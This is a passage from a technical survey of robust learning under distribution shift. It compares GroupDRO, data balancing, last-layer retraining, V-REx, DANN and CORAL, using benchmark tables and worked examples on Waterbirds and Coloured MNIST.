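| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

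With standard training, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI, because large networks can memorise their training data. Both algorithms reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, with almost no training loss. If every group's loss is close to zero, the average and the maximum are too, so the same network minimises both. Its errors on the rare groups appear only on new data, which GroupDRO doesn't use to set its group weights.

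Regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, prevents this. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the network's weights to the loss, and Sagawa and colleagues made it 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. They also used early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the data, and trained the image networks for one pass instead of 50 or 300.

A network that cannot fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and the objective determines where. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was only 35.7%, while GroupDRO's was 97.5%. Regularisation therefore made ERM much worse on rare groups and GroupDRO much better. (A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.)

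Waterbirds is a partial exception, because GroupDRO beat ERM there by 17 points even with standard training, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly. So the weights can affect which perfectly fitting solution a network reaches.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, GroupDRO's gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

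The groups do not have to be exactly right. Another CelebA experiment replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when GroupDRO had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Balancing the data

If GroupDRO works by giving rare groups more influence, fixed weights might do the same more simply. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often. After tuning, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and GroupDRO's 77.7%.

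For convex losses, there is always a fixed set of domain weights that gives GroupDRO's solution, although finding those weights may be as hard as running GroupDRO. For other losses, there may be no such set. In one example with two data points, GroupDRO's solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made a more thorough comparison. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings per method on each dataset and ran each setting five times. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead. "Reweighting" samples every group equally often, and "subsampling" discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. The table shows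 worst-group accuracy:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet it had the highest score on that dataset. On average, it was also about seven times faster than GroupDRO per pass through the data. On every dataset but MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that use group labels were small enough to be due to chance.

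Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading words are rare. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling throws away more than 95% of the data to remove a fairly mild problem, while GroupDRO can adjust the group weights more gently.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is surprisingly high at 85.5%, only 1.6 points below GroupDRO's. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard training. Much of GroupDRO's apparent benefit on this dataset therefore depends on how carefully researchers tune ERM.

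That tuning needs group labels too. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out for this purpose. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

### Retraining only the last layer

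A network that performs poorly on rare groups may still have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds with ERM. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

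The remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this. Train the network with ERM, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the second stage is just logistic regression and takes minutes. In their comparison of worst-group accuracy, DFR roughly matched GroupDRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI:

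| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, whereas GroupDRO needs them for all the training data. DFR can fail if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with an easy digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could recover enough information about the vehicle when the digit predicted the label correctly for 99% of the training images, but not when it did so for all of them.

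Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out set is unbalanced. Their evidence pointed to better group balance in the held-out set, rather than their initial hypothesis that fresh data improved the geometry of the features. Last-layer retraining therefore seems to be largely another form of data balancing. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR, a last-layer retraining method, to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious features.

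### More recent worst-group results

GroupDRO's scores on the older benchmarks have hardly changed. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO of 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments. *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR on Waterbirds, but has GroupDRO slightly ahead on CelebA.

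Newer methods have outperformed GroupDRO on other tasks. Across five tabular datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), GroupDRO with the true groups averaged 71.8% on the worst group, while a newer robust method reached 72.6% with groups it estimated itself and 73.7% with the true ones. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), GroupDRO excelled on the easy version of Spawrious, an image benchmark with misleading backgrounds. On the hard version, only two variants of the paper's own method exceeded 60% on the worst group.

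GroupDRO's guarantee assumes that only the proportions of the groups vary, so it does not cover changes within a group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

The benchmarks may also make tuning look too easy. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set and warn that tuning would be noisier with a skewed one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods with little data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. The rare groups had so few examples that choosing hyperparameters became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of a network's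 decisions to correct it generally did better than GroupDRO and DFR. However, Delzer and Bender applied GroupDRO to networks that had already learned the spurious feature, whereas it is usually applied from the start of training.

### From GroupDRO to V-REx

When the groups are domains, GroupDRO fails on Coloured MNIST because it considers only mixtures of the training domains. Krueger and colleagues extend it to domains that lie beyond them. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a new domain might continue that trend to 70% or lower. They call this idea risk extrapolation. Their first version, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), allows the weights on the domains to be negative:

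$$\max_{q} \; (q_1R_1 + \dots + q_mR_m) \;=\; (1 - m\,q_{\min}) \max_e R_e \;+\; q_{\min}\,(R_1 + \dots + R_m)$$

Here $q_e$ is the weight on domain $e$. The weights add up to 1, and each is at least a chosen minimum, $q_{\min}$. The right-hand side follows because the worst case gives every domain the minimum weight and adds the rest to the domain with the highest risk. With a minimum of zero, only the highest risk is left, which is GroupDRO. With a minimum of $1/m$, every domain has the same weight, which gives ERM if the domains are of equal size.

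The table scores the two rules for several minimum weights:

| Minimum weight | Weights on the 80% and 90% domains | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ERM) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| 0 (GroupDRO) | 1 and 0 | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| −1 | 2 and −1 | 0.683 | 0.562 |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 1.724 | 0.562 |

The shape rule scores better once the minimum weight is below about −0.31. The weights 2 and −1 describe a domain in which colour is right 2 × 80% − 90% = 70% of the time. The weights 8 and −7 describe the test domain, in which colour is right 10% of the time, and the score of 1.724 equals the colour rule's risk there. If the minimum weight is below −8, colour would have to be right less than 0% of the time, so the weights no longer describe a real domain.

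This works because the test domain differs from the training domains in the same way as they differ from each other, but by much more. If colour had been equally reliable in both training domains, a model relying on it would have had the same risk in both, leaving no difference to extrapolate.

With two domains, MM-REx is the average risk plus a multiple of the absolute difference between the two risks. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises the squared difference instead. For any number of domains, it minimises

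$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e \;+\; \beta \,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

With $\beta = 0$, V-REx is the same as ERM if the domains are of equal size, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx. One likely reason is that its penalty fades smoothly as the risks approach each other, while the gradient of MM-REx jumps whenever a different domain becomes the one with the highest risk.

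Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) showed in *Risk Variance Penalization* that penalising the standard deviation of the risks matches MM-REx for a suitable coefficient, which depends on the model and the data. V-REx penalises the variance instead, so it is closely related to MM-REx but not exactly equivalent.

### Scoring the two rules with V-REx

The colour rule's risks of 0.509 and 0.336 have a variance of about 0.0075, while the shape rule's risks are equal and have a variance of zero. Their scores are therefore

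$$\text{colour: } 0.845 + 0.0075\,\beta \qquad\qquad \text{shape: } 1.125$$

Shape wins once $\beta$ exceeds about 37. At $\beta = 100$, colour scores 1.598.

The gradient shows how V-REx moves a network away from colour. In effect, each domain has the weight

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. For the colour rule with $\beta = 100$, the weights are about 9.7 on the 80% domain and −7.7 on the 90% domain. A negative weight means that training deliberately raises the loss in the domain where the model does best. This looks perverse, but the model does well there only because colour is so reliable.

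A network could also mix the two features. In the simplified task, where each image has one bit for shape and one for colour, using colour in a way that helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong will reduce the risk more in the 90% domain. The two risks can therefore be equal only if the predictions ignore colour. With a large enough $\beta$, V-REx would also reject the predictor that Kamath and colleagues used to evade the IRM penalty, because its risks in their two training domains differ, at about 0.15 and 0.18.

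Krueger and colleagues prove that, for linear models, equal risks across domains are enough to identify the causes of the label. The proof requires that the training data include all the causes and that the amount of noise in the label be the same in every domain. It also requires three domains for each input variable, with the variable fixed at a different value in each, so 20 inputs would require 60 domains.

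### Tests against IRM

Krueger and colleagues first ran V-REx on the original Coloured MNIST, changing only the penalty and keeping the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test domain. Test accuracy was 68.7% for V-REx, 66.1% for MM-REx and 66.9% for IRM.

They then added covariate shift to the task in three ways. The training domains differed in how often the upper and lower halves of the digits appeared, how often particular digits appeared, or which of two shades of red and green were used. V-REx clearly beat IRM in all three cases.

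To check whether poor hyperparameters were to blame, they tried 340 random combinations at each level of shift. Under strong shift, no combination got IRM above 50% accuracy. V-REx exceeded 50% in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials for the three kinds of shift. So V-REx can work where IRM fails, but the right settings would be hard to find without a test domain.

A small example shows how equalising risks can protect against covariate shift. Suppose there are two types of input, A and B, and a model that can only choose how often to answer "A". Type B makes up 20% of one training domain and 30% of the other. ERM and GroupDRO both choose to answer "A" every time, with error rates of 20% and 30%. If type B makes up 90% of a new domain, the error rate there is 90%. The risks are equal only if the model answers "A" half the time, and then its error rate is 50% in every possible domain. This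 is the lowest worst-case error rate the model can achieve, but it makes many more errors in the training domains.

IRM does not favour either choice if the relation between label and input is the same in every domain. Larger networks can fit both types of input, so this protection matters less for them.

Outside Coloured MNIST, the results are mixed. In two simulated robot control tasks with added spurious inputs, V-REx beat both IRM and ERM, with hyperparameters chosen on a third task. On four image datasets from the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, V-REx, IRM and ERM scored within about 1.5 points of each other. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) tested ERM, IRM, risk extrapolation and a related algorithm on predicting how much energy a block of material stores when stretched, across domains that differed in properties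 such as the material's stiffness. In most cases, the algorithms designed for new domains did better than ERM.

V-REx is also sensitive to when $\beta$ is raised. On Coloured MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising it after about 100 passes through the data. Raising it too early stops the network from learning useful features, as with IRM. If it is raised too late, the method fails because the network has begun to memorise the training images, which drives the risks, and therefore their variance, towards zero.

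They suggest raising the penalty when accuracy on held-out data from the training domains starts to lag behind training accuracy. This rule needs no test domain, but they based it on the Coloured MNIST runs and did not test it on another task.

### When one domain is noisier than another

V-REx treats any difference in risk between domains as a sign that the model relies on something unstable, but a difference can also arise because one domain is harder. If one hospital's scans are blurred, even the ideal model will make more errors there. V-REx can then equalise the risks only by making the model worse at the other hospitals.

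In the example of a cause and an effect that Arjovsky and colleagues used to illustrate IRM, this problem leads V-REx to the wrong variable. The cause $X_1$ predicts $Y$ with a mean squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, because the noise in $Y$ differs between them. The effect $X_2$ is just $Y$ plus noise with a variance of 1, so predicting $Y = X_2$ gives an error of 1 in both domains. For a general predictor $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$, the risk is

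$$\sigma^2\left[(v_1+v_2-1)^2 + (v_2-1)^2\right] + v_2^2$$

This risk is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$. A large $\beta$ therefore makes V-REx predict from the effect alone, while IRM predicts from the cause alone.

The outcome reverses if only the noise in $X_2$ varies between domains. The risks are then equal only if the predictor ignores $X_2$, so V-REx finds the cause.

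Experiments on larger versions of this task agree with the algebra. When the noise in the effects varied, V-REx estimated the weights about as accurately as IRM. When the noise in the label varied, V-REx did much worse. In one case, the mean squared error of its weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2, compared with 0.1 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct this by subtracting the variance of the label from each domain's risk, but this did not solve the problem and made V-REx much less accurate on most of the tasks it had handled well.

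GroupDRO has a milder form of the same weakness. If one group has so much label noise that its risk is always the highest, that group receives nearly all the weight in training, even when the model can no longer improve on it. Unlike V-REx, GroupDRO never gives a group a negative weight, so making the model worse on easier groups never improves the training objective.

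## How do DANN and CORAL make features look alike across domains?

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) and correlation alignment (CORAL) both train the featuriser to produce features with a similar distribution in every domain. DANN measures the difference between domains with a second classifier, and CORAL measures it with a formula. Both methods began in domain adaptation, where the labelled training domain is called the source and the unlabelled test domain is called the target.

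### The bound behind feature matching

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the target error can be. For a two-class problem and any classifier $h$ from a chosen family, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \varepsilon^*$$

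The three terms on the right are:

- **Source error**, $\varepsilon_S(h)$: the share of source examples that $h$ gets wrong.
- **Divergence**, $d(S,T)$: take any two classifiers from the family and compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces.
- **Joint error**, $\varepsilon^*$: the source error plus the target error of the one classifier in the family for which this total is lowest.

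With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.3 and a joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 5% + 15% + 4% = 24%. The divergence can be as high as 2, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

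A program can also estimate this kind of divergence without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to predict which domain an input came from. If its error rate on new data is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing, 1 if it is wrong a quarter of the time, and 2 if it is never wrong.

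This suggests learning features that keep the source error low and make the domains hard to tell apart. The weak point is the joint error, which nobody can measure without target labels. It also depends on the features, so a featuriser that reduces the divergence may increase the joint error.

### How DANN works

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built the domain classifier into the network. DANN has three parts: the featuriser $\varphi$, the label classifier $w$ and a domain classifier $v$, which receives the same features as $w$ and predicts the domain. Training solves

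$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\;\max_{v}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w\circ\varphi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(v\circ\varphi)$$

Both losses are cross-entropies. As in ordinary training, the label classifier minimises the label loss and the domain classifier minimises the domain loss. The featuriser minimises the label loss but maximises the domain loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Ordinary software for training networks only minimises a loss. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer between the featuriser and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. It has no weights of its own and takes a few lines of code.

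One training step in domain generalisation goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from every training domain and compute their features.
2. Predict the labels and calculate the label loss.
3. Pass the same features through the reversal layer, predict the domains and calculate the domain loss.
4. Update both classifiers in the usual way, each to reduce its own loss.
5. Add the label gradient and the reversed domain gradient, and update the featuriser with the sum.

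Suppose an example from domain B has label 1 and a single feature with the value 2. The label classifier multiplies the feature by 0.5 and gives label 1 a probability of 73%. The domain classifier multiplies it by 1 and gives domain B a probability of 88%. Raising the feature would make both predictions more confident, so both gradients are negative, −0.134 for the label loss and −0.119 for the domain loss. With $\lambda = 1$, reversal changes the domain gradient to +0.119, and the sum is −0.015. The gradient step raises the feature only about a ninth as much as the label loss alone would. With $\lambda = 2$, the sum is +0.104, and the step lowers the feature, which makes the example look less like domain B but also makes the label prediction less confident.

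Early in training, the domain classifier is poor and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore started $\lambda$ at 0 and raised it towards 1. It reached 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. They did not scale the domain classifier's own updates by $\lambda$.

DANN was tested on domain adaptation, with unlabelled target images available during training. MNIST-M contains MNIST digits blended into colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

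| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic road signs → real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN did not improve accuracy when adapting a network from MNIST to SVHN, where the network scored about 25% without adaptation. The two datasets' features were far apart at the start, so matching seems to need some initial overlap.

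On reviews of four kinds of Amazon product, the gains were much smaller. Over twelve pairs of source and target, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. Features from a denoising method called mSDA raised these averages to 81.3% and 80.3%, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. This does not strictly contradict the theory, although Ganin and colleagues admit that it seems to. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the target error, and better features can lower the source error and the joint error by more than they raise the divergence.

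### How CORAL works

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced the domain classifier with a direct comparison of covariances. The covariance matrix $C$ of $d$ features has their variances on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The penalty is the squared difference between the two domains' matrices, summed over all entries and scaled:

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

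Training adds this to the label loss with a weight $\lambda$. There is no inner contest, so the whole network minimises one loss.

The original penalty ignores the means. If every feature in one domain were 100 higher than in the other, the covariances would be equal and the penalty would be zero. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested for domain generalisation, CORAL matches means as well. The code module *experiments.algorithms.deepCORAL*, which adapts their implementation for networks that process graphs, spells out the penalty for two domains:

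$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{d^2}\,\lVert C_A - C_B\rVert_F^2$$

Take two features of medical scans from two hospitals:

| Quantity | Hospital A | Hospital B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of feature 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of the two | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

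The covariance appears twice in each matrix, so the squared differences between the matrices' entries add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. The original penalty is 3/16, or about 0.19. The later version is 1/2 for the means plus 3/4 for the covariances, or 1.25. The two penalties have different scales, so a value of $\lambda$ that works well for one may not work well for the other.

Sun and Saenko point out that a network trained on the penalty alone could map every input to the same point, which would make the penalty zero and the features useless. The label loss prevents this. Sun and Saenko set the weight $\lambda$ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

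They tested CORAL on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object shown in Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital SLR photographs. Average accuracy over the six pairs of source and target rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.1%, and accuracy from Amazon to webcam rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. There was little room to improve between the webcam and the SLR camera, where the plain network was already at least 95% accurate. Without the penalty, the covariances of the Amazon and webcam features ended up more than 100 times further apart, so ordinary training on the source had made the domains look less alike.

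### From adaptation to generalisation

All these experiments had unlabelled inputs from the target domain. In domain generalisation, both methods can only match the training domains with each other. With $m$ training domains, DANN's domain classifier predicts one of $m$ labels, and its loss for perfectly matched features is $\ln m$, or 1.10 for three domains. CORAL averages its penalty over all pairs of domains, so over 3 pairs for three domains and 45 for ten.

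This change removes the guarantee, because the bound contains the divergence between the source and the target, and matching photographs with cartoons reduces only the divergence between those two. Sketches may still produce features unlike either. An exception is a test domain whose inputs are a mixture of the training domains' inputs, because features that have the same distribution in every training domain also have it in any mixture of them. For other test domains, the method relies on the assumption that a feature extractor that makes the training domains look alike will do the same for a new one.

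Domain generalisation has an advantage over domain adaptation because every training domain has labels. If matching two training domains gave cats from one the same features as dogs from the other, the label loss would rise. In adaptation, the label loss would not detect this mistake because the target domain has no labels.

### Colour matches perfectly

On Coloured MNIST, matching fails because colour has the same distribution in both training domains. The two labels are equally common, so half the digits are red in each domain, even though colour predicts the label better in one than in the other. A domain classifier that receives only the colour can do no better than guess, and the means and variances of colour are equal, so DANN and CORAL both treat colour as perfectly invariant. Shape is matched equally well, so the penalties don't favour either feature and the colour rule scores better,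 as it does under ERM.

Strong matching can make things worse by removing shape, the one feature that works in the test domain. Shape and colour agree in 65% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other, so a domain classifier that receives both can identify the domain correctly 52.5% of the time. If each image is reduced to its shape and colour, a deterministic featuriser can match the domains exactly only by keeping colour alone, shape alone or neither. Training risk is about 0.354 with both features, 0.423 with colour alone and 0.562 with shape alone, so a network under a very strong penalty would discard shape.

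Unlabelled test images would not help here, because half of the test digits are also red and so colour still has zero divergence. The failure comes entirely from the joint error. Any classifier that uses only colour has training and test errors that add up to at least 95%, and the bound for the colour rule is 110%, which is useless.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found similar results. When they held out the domain with the reversed colours and chose hyperparameters on the training domains, DANN scored 10.0% on the held-out domain, CORAL 9.9% and ERM 10.0%, as expected of a model that predicts from colour. When they chose hyperparameters using test-domain data, DANN scored 24.9%, CORAL 31.1% and ERM 28.7%, compared with 58.5% for IRM and 55.2% for V-REx. Poor tuning therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores of DANN and CORAL.

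### When matching does harm

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that perfect matching and zero source error together can still lead to a target error of 100%. Their example has inputs on a line:

- Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0. The label is 1 above −0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2. The label is 1 below 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

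A single rule, "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is right everywhere in both domains. If the featuriser adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's error rates in the two domains always add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

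The shift raises the joint error from 0 to 1 because the featuriser removed the divergence between the domains by matching the same features to different labels in each. The label loss would increase if this happened among labelled training domains, but a new domain's examples can still be mapped to features associated with the wrong labels.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound on test error that shows this danger. It replaces the joint error with the average difference between the two domains' label probabilities for the same features. On Coloured MNIST, the bound equals the actual test error for both rules. A red digit has label 1 with a probability of 85% in the pooled training data and 10% in the test domain, a difference of 75 percentage points. Adding the colour rule's training error of 15% gives a bound of 90%. For shape, the difference is zero, so the bound is its training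 error of 25%.

#### Different class proportions

A second result applies even when the featuriser does not swap the halves. Suppose half the scans at hospital A show a disease, but only a tenth of those at hospital B do. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier using them flags the same share of scans at both. If it flags half, at least 40% of its answers at B are wrong, and if it flags a tenth, at least 40% are wrong at A. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 40%. A feature that identified the disease perfectly would have a different distribution at each hospital, so exact matching rules it out.

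The theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers features that match only partly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance between the label distributions, $d_Y$, is at least as large as the distance between the feature distributions, $d_Z$, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2$$

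For the two hospitals, $d_Y$ is about 0.38. With perfectly matched features, the errors must add up to at least 7%, well below the 40% from the direct count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. It is zero in the example on the line, where both labels are equally common in both domains. The bound still shows that closer matching raises the minimum error when class proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result and calls algorithms that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

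To test the prediction, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between the digit datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory, but overfitting to the source could produce the same curve. On the Office dataset, Ganin and colleagues saw target accuracy decline slightly with DANN and much more when they switched off the domain classifier, so matching features reduced the decline there.

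### Matching within each class

Comparing the domains separately for each label could address the problems with both colour and class proportions. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced class-conditional DANN (C-DANN) for this purpose. One adversarial loss makes the features of each class indistinguishable across the training domains, and a second does the same for all classes together. The method needs labels in every domain, so it suits domain generalisation better than domain adaptation.

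In the hospital example, matching within each class removes the penalty on a feature that perfectly predicts the disease. Diseased scans look the same on that feature at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones. Only the proportions of diseased and healthy scans differ, and these don't affect the penalty.

Both methods now detect the difference in colour between domains. Among the images with label 1, 80% are red in the first training domain and 90% in the second, while 75% show a digit from the upper half in both. The table shows scores for the two rules, with each feature coded as 0 or 1 and using the version of CORAL that includes the means. For the domain classifier, guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and a lower loss means that it can detect a difference between the domains.

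| Quantity | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Average training risk | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Best domain loss, all images together | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| CORAL penalty, all images together | 0 | 0 |
| Best domain loss, within each label | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| CORAL penalty, within each label | 0.0149 | 0 |

When DANN and CORAL match features within each label, the shape rule scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 14 for DANN or 9.4 for CORAL. These thresholds come from comparing only two fixed rules, but their size shows that matching favours the shape rule only weakly. Ganin and colleagues never raised $\lambda$ above 1 in their image experiments.

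In practice C-DANN did little better on this task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 10.2% accuracy in the test domain. Tuning with test-domain data raised this to 33.8%, though that result varied widely between repetitions. They sampled $\lambda$ log-uniformly between 0.01 and 100, so only about a fifth of their trials used a value above 14. Tuning on the training domains would probably not have selected a successful trial anyway, since a model that ignores colour is less accurate there.

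Matching within classes can reject a good feature if the causes of the label become more or less common, as can MRI, the repair for IRM that compares outputs label by label. It also leaves few examples of each class to match. Office-Home, an image dataset that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, has 65 classes, so a batch of 32 images contains on average half an image of each. Even with matching within classes, the best answer for an ambiguous scan still depends on how common the disease is at that hospital.

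### Stability, cost and tuning

DANN can detect any difference that its domain classifier can learn, whereas CORAL compares only means and covariances, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability in one domain and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the other. CORAL's penalty would be zero, but a small domain classifier could tell the domains apart almost perfectly.

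This greater sensitivity makes DANN harder to train. Training rewards the featuriser for making the domain classifier wrong as well as for making it uncertain. But with two domains, a classifier that is always wrong can become always right by reversing its answers, so the two parts can keep changing in response to each other without converging. A single unusual example can also produce a very large gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a study of speech synthesis, describes capping the gradient from the domain classifier as a remedy.

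DANN's domain loss is also hard to interpret, because a loss at chance level can mean either that the features match or that the domain classifier has learned badly. Ganin and colleagues checked this on the Amazon reviews by training new domain classifiers on the finished features, and confirmed that DANN had brought the domains closer together. CORAL minimises its penalty directly, and Sun and Saenko describe their method as much simpler to optimise than gradient reversal.

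However, a network can reduce CORAL's penalty just by scaling down its features, a problem that IRMv1 avoids by fixing $w$. Dividing the features by ten and enlarging the last layer's weights to compensate makes the mean term 100 times smaller and the covariance term 10,000 times smaller. Penalising large weights limits this. Scaling down the features has less effect on DANN's penalty because the domain classifier can also enlarge its weights to compensate.

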